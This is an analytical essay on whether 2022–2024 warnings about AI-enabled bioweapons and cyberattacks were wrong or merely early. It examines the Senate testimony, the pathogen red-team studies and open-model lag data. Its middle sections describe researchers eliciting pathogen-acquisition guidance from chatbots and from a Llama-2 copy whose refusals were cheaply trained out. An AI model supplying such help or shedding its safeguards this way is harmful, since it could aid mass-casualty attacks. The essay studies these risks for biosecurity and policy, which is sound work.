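# The “not yet” explanation: AI misuse warnings issued before the dangerous capabilities existed

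## What it means to call a warning early rather than wrong

Warnings about the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) concern harm that people might do with AI on purpose, rather than accidents or AI systems that humans lose control of. Researchers, company heads and governments issued many such warnings between 2022 and 2024. They repeatedly warned that AI would help people make biological weapons and carry out serious cyberattacks.

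No mass-casualty attack with AI followed in those years. In early 2026, Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* still reported that AI-enabled biological attacks "haven't happened yet". In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found "limited real-world exposure" to catastrophic risks from AI, a category that also includes loss of control, while AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks were already common. Yet in 2025 the companies that build the most capable systems had begun to say that their models might be near the level at which the danger starts. Because the disaster did not come when some people expected it, but the capability for it might only now be arriving, the earlier warnings can be read either as false alarms or as sound warnings that came too soon.

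### The not-yet explanation and its rivals

The not-yet explanation is the claim that a predicted misuse catastrophe has not happened because the AI capability it depends on did not exist yet. Anyone who offers it is making two claims. The first is that no system available during the period could do the dangerous thing. The second is that if such a system had been in circulation, the catastrophe would have happened, or would at least have become much more likely. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Suppose that no AI system in 2024 could guide an amateur through making a weapon, and that no amateur wanted to make one. The missing capability would then explain very little, because no amateur would have used it.

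Three explanations other than missing AI capabilities could account for the years without the predicted harm. The threat model, which describes the steps by which a given kind of person would use AI to cause a given harm, may have been wrong about at least one step. Safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans may have kept people from misusing a model that was capable enough. Or attackers may have both the motive and a capable enough model but be slow to adopt new tools, in which case the attack is still to come.

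Some people doubt the threat model because biological attacks are so rare. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, then extra skill from an AI model changes less than the warnings assumed. But they may also be rare because few people have both the motive and the skill, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could supply the skill to people who already have the motive. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University pointed out in the Transformer article that there have been fewer than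 a couple of dozen bioattacks ever, too few to show whether lack of knowledge holds people back.

The case for safeguards rests on misuse that companies have caught, but banning an account stops a catastrophe only if the model could have contributed to one. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) discussed five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic had disclosed and in which it had banned the accounts. He wrote that most people who read such a disclosure conclude either that AI has made biological weapons "frighteningly accessible" or that the safeguards worked and all is well. He found neither conclusion very useful without knowing what the AI could and could not have helped the person do.

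For the years before 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) favours the not-yet explanation more directly. This April 2025 version of the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities states that none of the models OpenAI had tested so far was "yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. If that is right, safeguards cannot be what prevented a catastrophe with OpenAI's models up to that point. But this is a company's judgement of its own products, and it defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so an attack that killed fifty people would not count. The statement also doesn't show what people would have done with better models, which is the causal half of the not-yet explanation.

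All four explanations fit a period in which nothing happened, and more than one can be true at once. Their predictions differ once people have access to a capable model. If lack of capability was preventing harm, harm should then become markedly more likely. If the threat model was wrong, the new model should make no difference. If adoption was slow, harm should follow after a lag, and anyone offering this explanation should state the lag's length beforehand. If safeguards were preventing harm, it should appear first with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. A person who runs such a model on private hardware can train the refusals out of it and has no account that a company could suspend.

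### Three kinds of claim in one warning

People often judge a warning as a single thing, true or false, when its author has in fact made several claims at once.

A capability claim is a prediction that AI systems will be able to do something dangerous by some date. In its 2025 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach a "High" level of biological capability on the company's own scale. It added that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. The post did not forecast that anyone would be hurt.

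A harm claim is a prediction that people will use AI to cause damage of a stated size by some date. It requires much more than a claim about capability alone, because the capability has to arrive, someone has to try to use it, and the attempt has to succeed. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster might put the chance that the capability arrives in time at 80 percent, the chance that anyone then makes a serious attempt at 25 percent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 20 percent. The chance of harm is then 4 percent, and with odds like these, even being nearly certain about the technology would not justify predicting the attack.

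A conditional claim is a claim that a capability would be dangerous if nothing were done about it. Adding a date makes it a conditional forecast, which applies only if the stated condition holds. Amodei's worry, as Transformer quoted it, is conditional on access: if a large number of malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". It has no horizon, meaning a stated period within which something will or may happen.

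In an invented example, a security analyst predicts in January 2023 that by the end of 2025 an AI system will be able to break into a hospital's computer network with no human help, and that criminals will have used such systems to shut down at least ten hospitals for a week or more. In March 2024, testers build a replica of a hospital network, and an AI system breaks into it unaided. By the end of 2025, criminals have not shut down a single hospital this way. The analyst was right about the capability, which arrived twenty-one months before the deadline, but wrong about the harm. The not-yet explanation doesn't account for the miss, because the capability existed for more than half of the three-year period. The cause might be a mistaken threat model, good safeguards or criminals who were slow to use the technology, but the dates alone are not enough to determine which.

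A critic could fairly object that a replica is not a hospital. The analyst invited this objection by leaving out resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for what counts as a forecast coming true or failing. The difference also matters with real systems. The World Internet Conference experts reported that leading models had carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defences, but could not yet complete the whole process against well-defended targets. Whether that makes "AI can hack a network by itself" true depends on which network the forecaster meant.

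Now suppose the analyst had added "unless hospitals cut their patient systems off from the internet", and in 2024 the hospitals did so. Nobody can then mark the harm claim right or wrong, because it applied only if the systems stayed connected, but anyone can still check the capability claim. People issue warnings partly in the hope that somebody will act, and when somebody does, the most important part of the warning becomes the hardest to judge.

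### "Not yet" before the date and after it

A warning can include the words "not yet" from the start, or its author can add them after the predicted date has passed.

Panjabi gave a clear example of the advance kind from a disease outbreak. In 2023, while he was at the White House, word came that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the President at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread from person to person would mark the start of a pandemic. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unexpected rise. His "not yet" could have turned out wrong within days, and everyone in the room knew what evidence would show that.

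He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and has named three things he is watching for. The first is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to get past experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. The second is an order to a DNA supplier, or a run in an automated laboratory, that involves a worrying sequence designed by AI. The third is proof that AI has substantially cut the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs each with a response. All three could be observed before a catastrophe, which is a large part of their value.

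Other advance uses of "not yet" are less precise. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were not yet capable enough, but that systems able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm would come "soon". This forecast has no deadline, so a reader can test it only roughly. In September 2026, the biosecurity writer Steph Guerra argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective". Guerra's headline includes the claim that "we still have a window" but no date for when it closes.

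The other use of "not yet" comes after a forecast has failed. In a variation on the hospital example, no AI system can break into even the replica by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 the analyst explains that the technology was not there yet. That may be true, but the analyst had said the capability would exist by the end of 2025, so using this explanation to excuse the harm claim admits that the capability claim failed. If the original warning had set no date for the capability, the analyst could have given the same explanation without admitting any error. The charge of crying wolf is hardest to answer in such cases.

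An analyst who adds "not yet" afterwards is defending the earlier warning, whereas saying it in advance would have been a forecast. The defence can be a good one if it rests on evidence other than the missing catastrophe, such as tests from the time showing that models could not do what the warning described. If the analyst then says the attacks will come by 2028, that is a new forecast with its own deadline, and the old one still counts as wrong.

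### The two dates that "early" requires

An early warning is usually a good thing because it leaves time to prepare. As a criticism, "early" means that the warning's author expected the danger sooner than it came. Showing this requires both the forecast date and the date the capability arrived. If an analyst predicted the capability for the end of 2025 and the first capable system appeared in March 2027, the claim was early by about fifteen months. If no such system ever appears, the claim was wrong. Until one appears, anyone who calls the claim early is predicting that one will.

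If a warning's author gave a forecast date, it is usually easy to find. The date the capability arrived is harder to establish, because researchers have to infer it from tests and disagree about what the tests should measure. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful or related task with AI than with other resources such as web search. Developers define a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point where a model gives meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known biological or chemical threats. Two details of this definition can change the arrival date. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model may count as helpful even if it adds little to what a person could find today. OpenAI also defines a novice as anyone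 with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes both complete beginners and trained virologists. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and AI might become useful to sophisticated actors in a different year.

Developers' announcements don't reliably show when a dangerous capability arrived, because what they report is a decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold, sometimes as a precaution without proof. The decisions of 2025 were precautionary. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether its model needed the stronger protections, and OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacked "definitive evidence". A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was somewhat confused about how a model that has reached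 the level differs from one the company treats as if it had. The difference matters for dating because a precautionary decision marks when a company stopped being sure that its model was safe without extra protection, while the capability itself may have come earlier, later or not at all.

Later sources do not agree on a date either. In October 2025 the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that AI "could soon" help people develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested". That December, according to Transformer, OpenAI described a newer model as "on the cusp" of helping novices do severe biological harm, months after it had begun to treat an earlier model as past that threshold. Bill Gates said in 2026 that AI had crossed the threshold for bio-attack capability that year. Panjabi agreed that AI had crossed a threshold in designing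 weapons, but held that the barriers between a design and a physical pathogen remained. A 2023 warning of a dangerous capability by 2025 was therefore about right, a year early, or still unresolved, depending on whose threshold one uses and whether the warning was about designing a weapon or making one.

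## Warnings about open models and pathogens, 2022–2023

Several of the best-known early warnings gave no date, so nobody can call them early or late, as one could with the hospital forecast. Some described the danger as already present, while others said it depended on better AI or a discovery in biology. The not-yet explanation therefore fits some of these warnings much better than others. It also matters whether "not yet" was in the original text or was added after somebody objected.

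### Toxic molecules in six hours

The oldest of these warnings concerned chemical weapons. A Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to tell an arms control conference how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues normally had their software avoid molecules it predicted to be toxic, but for the conference they had it look for them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their target score, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules it predicted to be even more toxic. Ekins later described the experiment in a talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

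The team published the result in March 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, called it a "wake-up call" and noted that nobody had made any of the molecules. Urbina and his colleagues described the danger as already present, warning that "it only takes one bad apple", such as a hostile state. The not-yet explanation is hard to apply here because the warning was about the software of 2022. If the AI could already do the design work, something else has to explain any later years without an AI-designed chemical attack.

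In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that something possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology readily helped weapons development. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University, also interviewed for the article, thought such a fast supply of candidate molecules could still speed up the work. The experiment can't settle their disagreement because the team deliberately stopped at predictions.

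The team also held back details of its method, and Ekins recalled that the editor and reviewers removed more. In his slides, he asked of the publication, "should it have even happened?" The caution was reasonable, but it left outsiders with less to check, and the later pathogen studies had the same problem.

### An hour in a classroom

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) turned to pandemics and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. "Dual-use" technology can serve good or harmful ends. In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and pointed the groups to published information about how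 scientists obtain such viruses.

Soice and colleagues described this as "a qualitative classroom exercise". It showed that chatbots would talk about the subject, often without any trickery. But it had no control group attempting the same task without the chatbots, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much uplift the chatbots provided.

The June 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues included the "not yet" caveat when it was published, stating that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". Soice and colleagues attributed this mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses could reliably start a pandemic, and less to the limits of the chatbots or their safeguards. They predicted that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified".

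The paper's warning is a conditional forecast with no date, and the condition is a discovery in virology. Anyone who now explains the quiet years after 2023 by saying that AI was too weak is correcting the warning rather than defending it. The paper's own explanation would be that no one has yet published a sufficiently dangerous virus, and better AI would change that only by helping to find one.

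### An open model with its refusals removed

Some of the same researchers turned to open-weight models in October 2023. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 17 participants, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. They questioned two copies of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight language model that Meta had released that July. One copy had its ordinary safeguards. Other developers had trained the second, which the researchers called "Spicy", not to refuse requests.

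The participants had between one and three hours to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and the researchers told them to be open about their pretend plan to use it as a weapon. The team chose this virus because immunity in today's population makes it unlikely to cause another severe pandemic. The ordinary copy of the model almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. No participant got all the information they needed, although one came very close. The altered copy could supply the missing pieces when the researchers themselves asked for them, but it also made up facts and references, which had wasted a good deal of the participants' time.

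The argument about open weights depends only partly on these results. Meta's training run cost several million dollars, by the paper's estimate, while making the uncensored copy cost $200. Anyone can therefore cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the model back. If a later model is capable enough to help with a pandemic, releasing its weights makes that help available without restrictions. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but the idea that a later model would be capable enough was an extrapolation from Llama 2.

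Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, and added, "Future models will." This is closer to the not-yet explanation than anything in the classroom paper because the missing piece is AI capability, but it gives no year. The wording comes from a version dated 1 November 2023, which the team had revised after criticism, and the first version may have been less careful. One small hint that the emphasis changed is that the reference list of *Forbidden Science* (2025), a study of how AI models refuse scientific questions, gives the paper's title without the word "future", which may be the original title.

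### The quarrel over evidence

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay by one of the critics, appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2023. It sets two requirements for restricting open models because of biological weapons. The models must offer information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a serious obstacle. The essay compares the problem with atomic bombs, where the hard part is probably getting refined uranium rather than learning the physics. Neither of the two pathogen studies had a group that used only web search, so neither could show that the models met the first requirement. The essay also argues that if modern web search had not been invented until 2020, the argument in Gopal and colleagues' paper would have applied equally well to search engines.

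The essay also criticised how the evidence was cited. Its author followed every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some led to company statements based on data that outsiders could not see, and one led to an overview that itself called the risks "still largely speculative". The only experiment that bore directly on the question was the classroom exercise. Other policy papers also cited it. One, from the Center for AI Safety, omitted the original study's "cannot yet" in a passage saying that systems like ChatGPT could give "step-by-step instructions" for creating the deadliest known pathogens.

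*Propaganda or Science* also traced much of this work to one funder, Open Philanthropy, and suggested that the funder was paying for conclusions it already held. Open Philanthropy did fund much of the work, and Gopal and colleagues acknowledge its support, but that doesn't show that any finding is false. The complaint about design is more damaging, because an experiment with no search-only group could not have shown that open models added nothing.

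Some readers thought the essay attacked a position that was not in the policy paper. One of them quoted a footnote from the paper, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". The footnote also disclaims any prediction about the next generation of models, and its only request is that developers assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back. So the policy paper already contained a "not yet" before the essay criticised it, or something even weaker, since it leaves open whether the danger will come with the next models or much later. No later event can show that its timing was wrong. Another commenter reported a less guarded claim by one of Gopal's co-authors, who had said that very week that releasing Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold that models have not yet crossed.

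A member of Gopal's team, who was not speaking for the whole team, replied on the forum and agreed that a control group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed having one and decided against it. The researcher accepted that without a control group, the study did not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. But the researcher maintained the main point, that future open models would be more capable, would make up less information, and would give more people access to pathogens.

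To defend that point, the researcher described language models as cheap expert tutors and asked whether the sceptics would bet on them having almost no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years. The bet finally gave a time frame, but for ordinary research rather than weapons, and a sceptic could lose it and still be right that weapons are difficult for other reasons. Another forum user asked for evidence that people were held back by a lack of tutoring rather than the difficulty of manufacturing. The researcher replied that, based on experience in a synthetic biology laboratory, a chatbot could by then probably answer most of the questions beginners brought to senior colleagues. That is plausible, but testing it requires a control group. RAND and OpenAI published studies with control groups in 2024.

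The concession left the paper dependent on its forecast about future models. Within days of publication, the study's evidence about Llama 2 no longer supported a claim about present danger. The forecast could still be right, but only later models could test it. Appealing to future models was not an excuse for a missed date, because the paper had never given one.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quantified that claim in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He wrote it soon after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that if developers released open-weight models with that ability, around 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if such models stayed closed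 and had good safeguards. That figure is an average over the possible outcomes for a year, and in nearly all of them no extra pandemic happens.

Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic of that kind by "somewhat more than 0.1%". At exactly 0.1 percent, that is 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance has to be about a third of a percent, or some of the pandemics have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt did stress that most of the expected harm comes from rare and enormous events, and that one attack could inspire others. He called the estimate quite uncertain and said it depended heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists. One reader thought 0.1 percent too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have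 cheap ways of doing great damage and rarely use them.

Even with an estimated added chance of a third of a percent a year, a decade without any such pandemic would be about 97 percent likely, so Greenblatt would not need the "not yet" explanation to account for it, and a critic could not use it to refute him. People can check whether open models have reached the ability on which the estimate is conditioned and, to some extent, the assumption about how many people would try.

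Greenblatt did not conclude that people worried about AI should campaign against such releases. He put the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30 percent, and thought open models probably reduce this larger risk by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He would not campaign for the releases either, calling them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thought strict screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the danger at this level of ability, though not once AI could help substantially with research into new weapons. His figure of 100,000 deaths therefore assumes that biological defences stay roughly at their 2025 level.

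### When the "future models" arrived

To estimate roughly when the condition shared by Greenblatt and Gopal's team would be met, one can take the date when a closed model may have reached the dangerous level and add the time open-weight models need to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far open models lag with an index that combines many tests of ability, and collects its findings over time in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* instead used 17 tests and separated the public ones from the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The lag was about twice as long on the private tests, which suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites a United States government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model. Anthropic's precautionary decision about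 Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the obvious candidate for a starting date.

| Measure of the delay | Delay | Date implied by a May 2025 start |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average found in October 2025 | about 3 months | August 2025 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | September 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months | September–November 2025 |
| FutureSearch, citing the US evaluation | 8 months | January 2026 |
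| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | January–March 2026 |

Comparing individual scores gives an even earlier date. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 when it came out in July 2025, two months after Claude Opus 4, which scored 143.4. By these measures, the "future models" in Gopal and colleagues' 2023 warning arrived between July 2025 and March 2026, about 21 to 29 months later.

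None of these figures comes from a biology test, and general ability is a poor guide to the biological threshold. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 on the same index in April 2025, well above Claude Opus 4, yet Greenblatt listed it among the models that companies had released without safeguards of the kind Anthropic had just added. He noted that o3 beat expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which he considered the best public test, but he put the chance that it could substantially help someone make a weapon at only about 35 percent. An open model could also match a closed one in general ability but be worse at virology, particularly if its developer had left virology papers out of the training data, as Greenblatt recommends.

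The time open models take to catch up to the frontier also differs between fields. For cyber skills, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months, and Epoch AI found six to seven months in October 2026. If biology is similar, open models would have reached the level of Claude Opus 4 by the end of 2025. A virology score for an open model with its refusals trained out would be much better evidence than this analogy.

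The starting date may also be too early, since Anthropic's decision was only a precaution. If the capability did not arrive in closed models until December 2025, when OpenAI made its "on the cusp" statement, delays of four to ten months would put open models at that level between April and October 2026. Those dates have also passed. Anyone who still says that open models are not yet capable enough now needs biology test results to support the claim.

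## The 2023 Senate forecast of biological misuse within two to three years

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a United States Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to supply all the hard-to-find expertise needed for a biological attack. Unlike the people who ran the pathogen studies, he gave a timeframe for his warning. The forecast was conditional, and readers can compare it with his later writing on the subject.

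### What Amodei predicted

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already problems, while AI systems that might threaten humanity as a whole were a long-term concern. The risks in between were those "we will face in two to three years", chiefly that people would use AI's growing skill in science to cause large-scale destruction. He asked the senators to concentrate on these.

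Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and the team examined whether AI models could supply it. The models of 2023 could do so for some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He gave no count of the steps and no error rate, and offered senators a private briefing instead. That was a sensible precaution, but it left outsiders without a baseline for measuring later progress.

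Amodei extrapolated from this trend and saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would supply "all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless "appropriate guardrails" were in place by then. Such systems might give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack.

Amodei made a hedged claim about capability and did not predict an attack. He also did not say what probability he meant by "substantial". If he meant 30 percent, the capability would probably not arrive by the deadline, and its absence would count only slightly against his forecast.

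Amodei said at the hearing that the models of 2023 did not yet have the capability he was warning about. His window of two to three years, counted from the day of the hearing, runs from July 2025 to July 2026. The absence of such misuse in 2023 and 2024 therefore doesn't count against his forecast. Anyone who says "not yet" about the same capability after July 2026 is conceding that it took longer than he predicted.

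The condition is harder to interpret. Refusals and filters limit what a user can get from a model, but the model may still have the knowledge. A tester with access to a copy without those safeguards could therefore still check the capability. The condition matters more for the second half of the claim, about how many people would gain the ability. Anthropic had added safeguards to its own model by the time of the hearing, but Amodei warned that malicious people could build their own AI, steal one from a company or adapt an open model. He didn't say whether the condition would still hold if most companies had guardrails and one did not.

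He was vaguer about other fields, writing only that Anthropic suspected "similar misuse may be possible" with cyberattacks, chemistry and nuclear technology. He reported no study of these fields and gave no date in that sentence, although he had named the same fields earlier, when he introduced the two-to-three-year risks.

### The extrapolation

Amodei called his extrapolation "straightforward". He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. He did not give the combined growth rate, but it can be calculated from these figures.

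| Factor | Growth in one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2–5 times | 4–25 times | 8–125 times |
| Speed of chips | 1.4–2 times | 2–4 times | 2.8–8 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| All three multiplied | 5.7–20 times | 32–400 times | about 180–8,000 times |

By this estimate, developers would train the leading models of July 2025 with at least 32 times the effective computing power of 2023. In his testimony, Amodei did not connect a 32-fold increase, or an 8,000-fold one, to the number of missing steps in biology that a model could fill in. He relied on experience instead. He had helped document the smooth improvement of AI systems at OpenAI in 2018, and he reminded the senators that two years before the hearing, people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke.

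That is a fair reason to expect better models, but a weaker reason to expect one that can fill in *every* step, because small error rates compound over a long task. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. A forecaster would need to know how quickly the error rates were falling, and Amodei published nothing on that.

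Amodei told the senators that the key to testing for biological risk was "to have world experts". Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so the study's design also leaves open whether a model that helps them fill in a step would do the same for the newcomers he was worried about.

The extrapolation also covers only knowledge. An attacker needs materials, practical laboratory skill and a reason to kill large numbers of people, and faster chips do not directly provide any of these. Amodei briefly acknowledged at the hearing that other barriers exist, calling the need for specialised expertise "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", but he did not discuss those other barriers in 2023.

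### How the condition got lost

Amodei was the first to drop the condition about guardrails. According to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he read out a shorter version of his statement that left it out of the forecast. The spoken version also ended more strongly, as it referred to AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" rather than to people gaining the "technical capability" for an attack.

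His wording varied further when he answered questions. At one point he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is a stronger claim than saying there was a substantial risk. Near the end he named 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and repeated the condition that without restraints on what people could do with AI, "we're going to have a really bad time". Taken as calendar years, those dates move the end of the window from July to December 2026. The prepared text is the better version to score because he had time to weigh its wording.

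Before any witness spoke, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that it might be less. That meant July 2025 at the latest, which was the earliest date in Amodei's forecast of two to three years.

The press coverage followed the spoken version. *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023), a Fox News report published the next day, opened with the claim that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving malicious people the capacity for biological attacks. The opening has no condition, and "a few years" has no clear end. The article quotes Amodei's spoken words rather than his written ones, so the reporter probably left out the condition because Amodei didn't say it aloud.

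The written version lost its qualifications in a different way. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei's line about widening "the range of actors" able to mount an attack but leaves out the sentence before it, which mentioned both the guardrails and the date. Without them, the line is a statement about AI's potential that no event could prove wrong.

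### Bengio and Matheny

Blumenthal's "a number of you" overstated the count, because Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who testified beside Amodei, had given no date for biological misuse. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) expected AI to match humans at most mental tasks in "a few years to a couple of decades". He was most worried about the short end of that range, five years or less, because governments would probably need longer to prepare. The range extends to about 2043, so this forecast will not be settled for a long time.

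Bengio described deliberate misuse as "already a possibility with present systems" and expected better AI to make the danger worse. As one example, he said non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on how to "design pandemic-grade pathogens". He was citing the MIT classroom exercise, which had involved known viruses rather than newly designed ones, and he left out its "cannot yet" caveat. The not-yet explanation cannot defend this claim or the 2022 warning about toxic molecules, because both described a danger that already existed.

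Amodei also pointed the senators to earlier testimony by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who he said had raised "some similar concerns". In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) had told another Senate committee on 8 March that AI posed grave security challenges, including "the design of advanced biological weapons". He recommended more spending on biodefence because AI might help someone design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones, but he did not say when this might become possible.

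The two warnings are also less alike than Amodei suggested. Matheny worried about how destructive the worst pathogen could become, while Amodei worried about how many people could produce one. A model might help a skilled laboratory design a new pathogen but be of little use to an amateur, or the reverse. Of the three warnings, only Amodei's gave a timeframe for biological misuse.

### What Amodei and Anthropic said later

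On 31 October 2024, fifteen months after the hearing, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, or by the end of April 2026. Amodei's forecast window began in July 2025, so a government that took the full eighteen months would have acted nine months into it.

Anthropic also restated the forecast, writing that "about a year ago" it had warned of "real risks" from advanced models within two to three years, both from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The timing is nearly the same, with three extra months if counted from October 2023, but the content changed more. The restatement gives cyberattacks the same weight as biology, although Amodei had only suspected a risk there. It also replaces filling in "all the missing pieces" with "real risks", a much easier standard to meet.

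Anthropic believed the world was now "substantially closer" to those risks. Its best evidence was the improvement in models' general scientific ability. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the top score had risen from 38.8 percent in November 2023 to 77.3 percent in September 2024, compared with 81.2 percent for human experts. But Anthropic also said that the uplift from a leading model, compared with existing software and the internet, was "still relatively small", though growing quickly. This small uplift is consistent with the forecast, whose window had not yet opened, and it shows that a model can score close to experts on an exam while adding relatively little useful help.

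Amodei returned to the subject at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, halfway through the window. The essay's biology passages are the fullest account he has given of his threat model, though Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wrote that language models were "approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process.

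After thirty of the thirty-six months, Amodei was still not sure the capability had arrived. He had kept the condition and become more precise about who worried him. In 2023 he had spoken only of a wider "range of actors". A model that could help an engineer but not a school leaver would meet the 2026 description, but it is unclear whether it would have met the 2023 one.

The essay filled in much of what the extrapolation left out. Amodei imagined a model coaching an ordinary person over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. He also argued that people able to release a plague tend to have careers and a lot to lose, while those who want to kill at random usually lack the discipline. AI could break that link by giving the second group the skill.

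He also gave what he considered the best objection to his own view, that malicious people may not use the help even when they have it. Biological weapons can infect the attacker and are hard to aim, and months of careful work may be more than most disturbed people can manage. Amodei called this "very flimsy protection", since some terrorists are patient and one success would be enough. But he thought attacks probably would not start as soon as they became widely possible. He expected a serious risk of a major attack to build up over "a few years of time". This new claim is about harm, and the few years begin when the capability becomes widespread, which he did not date.

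Amodei criticised the sceptics for changing their objection. He wrote that in 2023 they had said everything dangerous was already on Google, and that when this became untenable they "retreated" to saying that models could not help with the whole process. He has a point, but sceptics were entitled to raise the later objection because he had forecast that AI would fill in *all* the steps.

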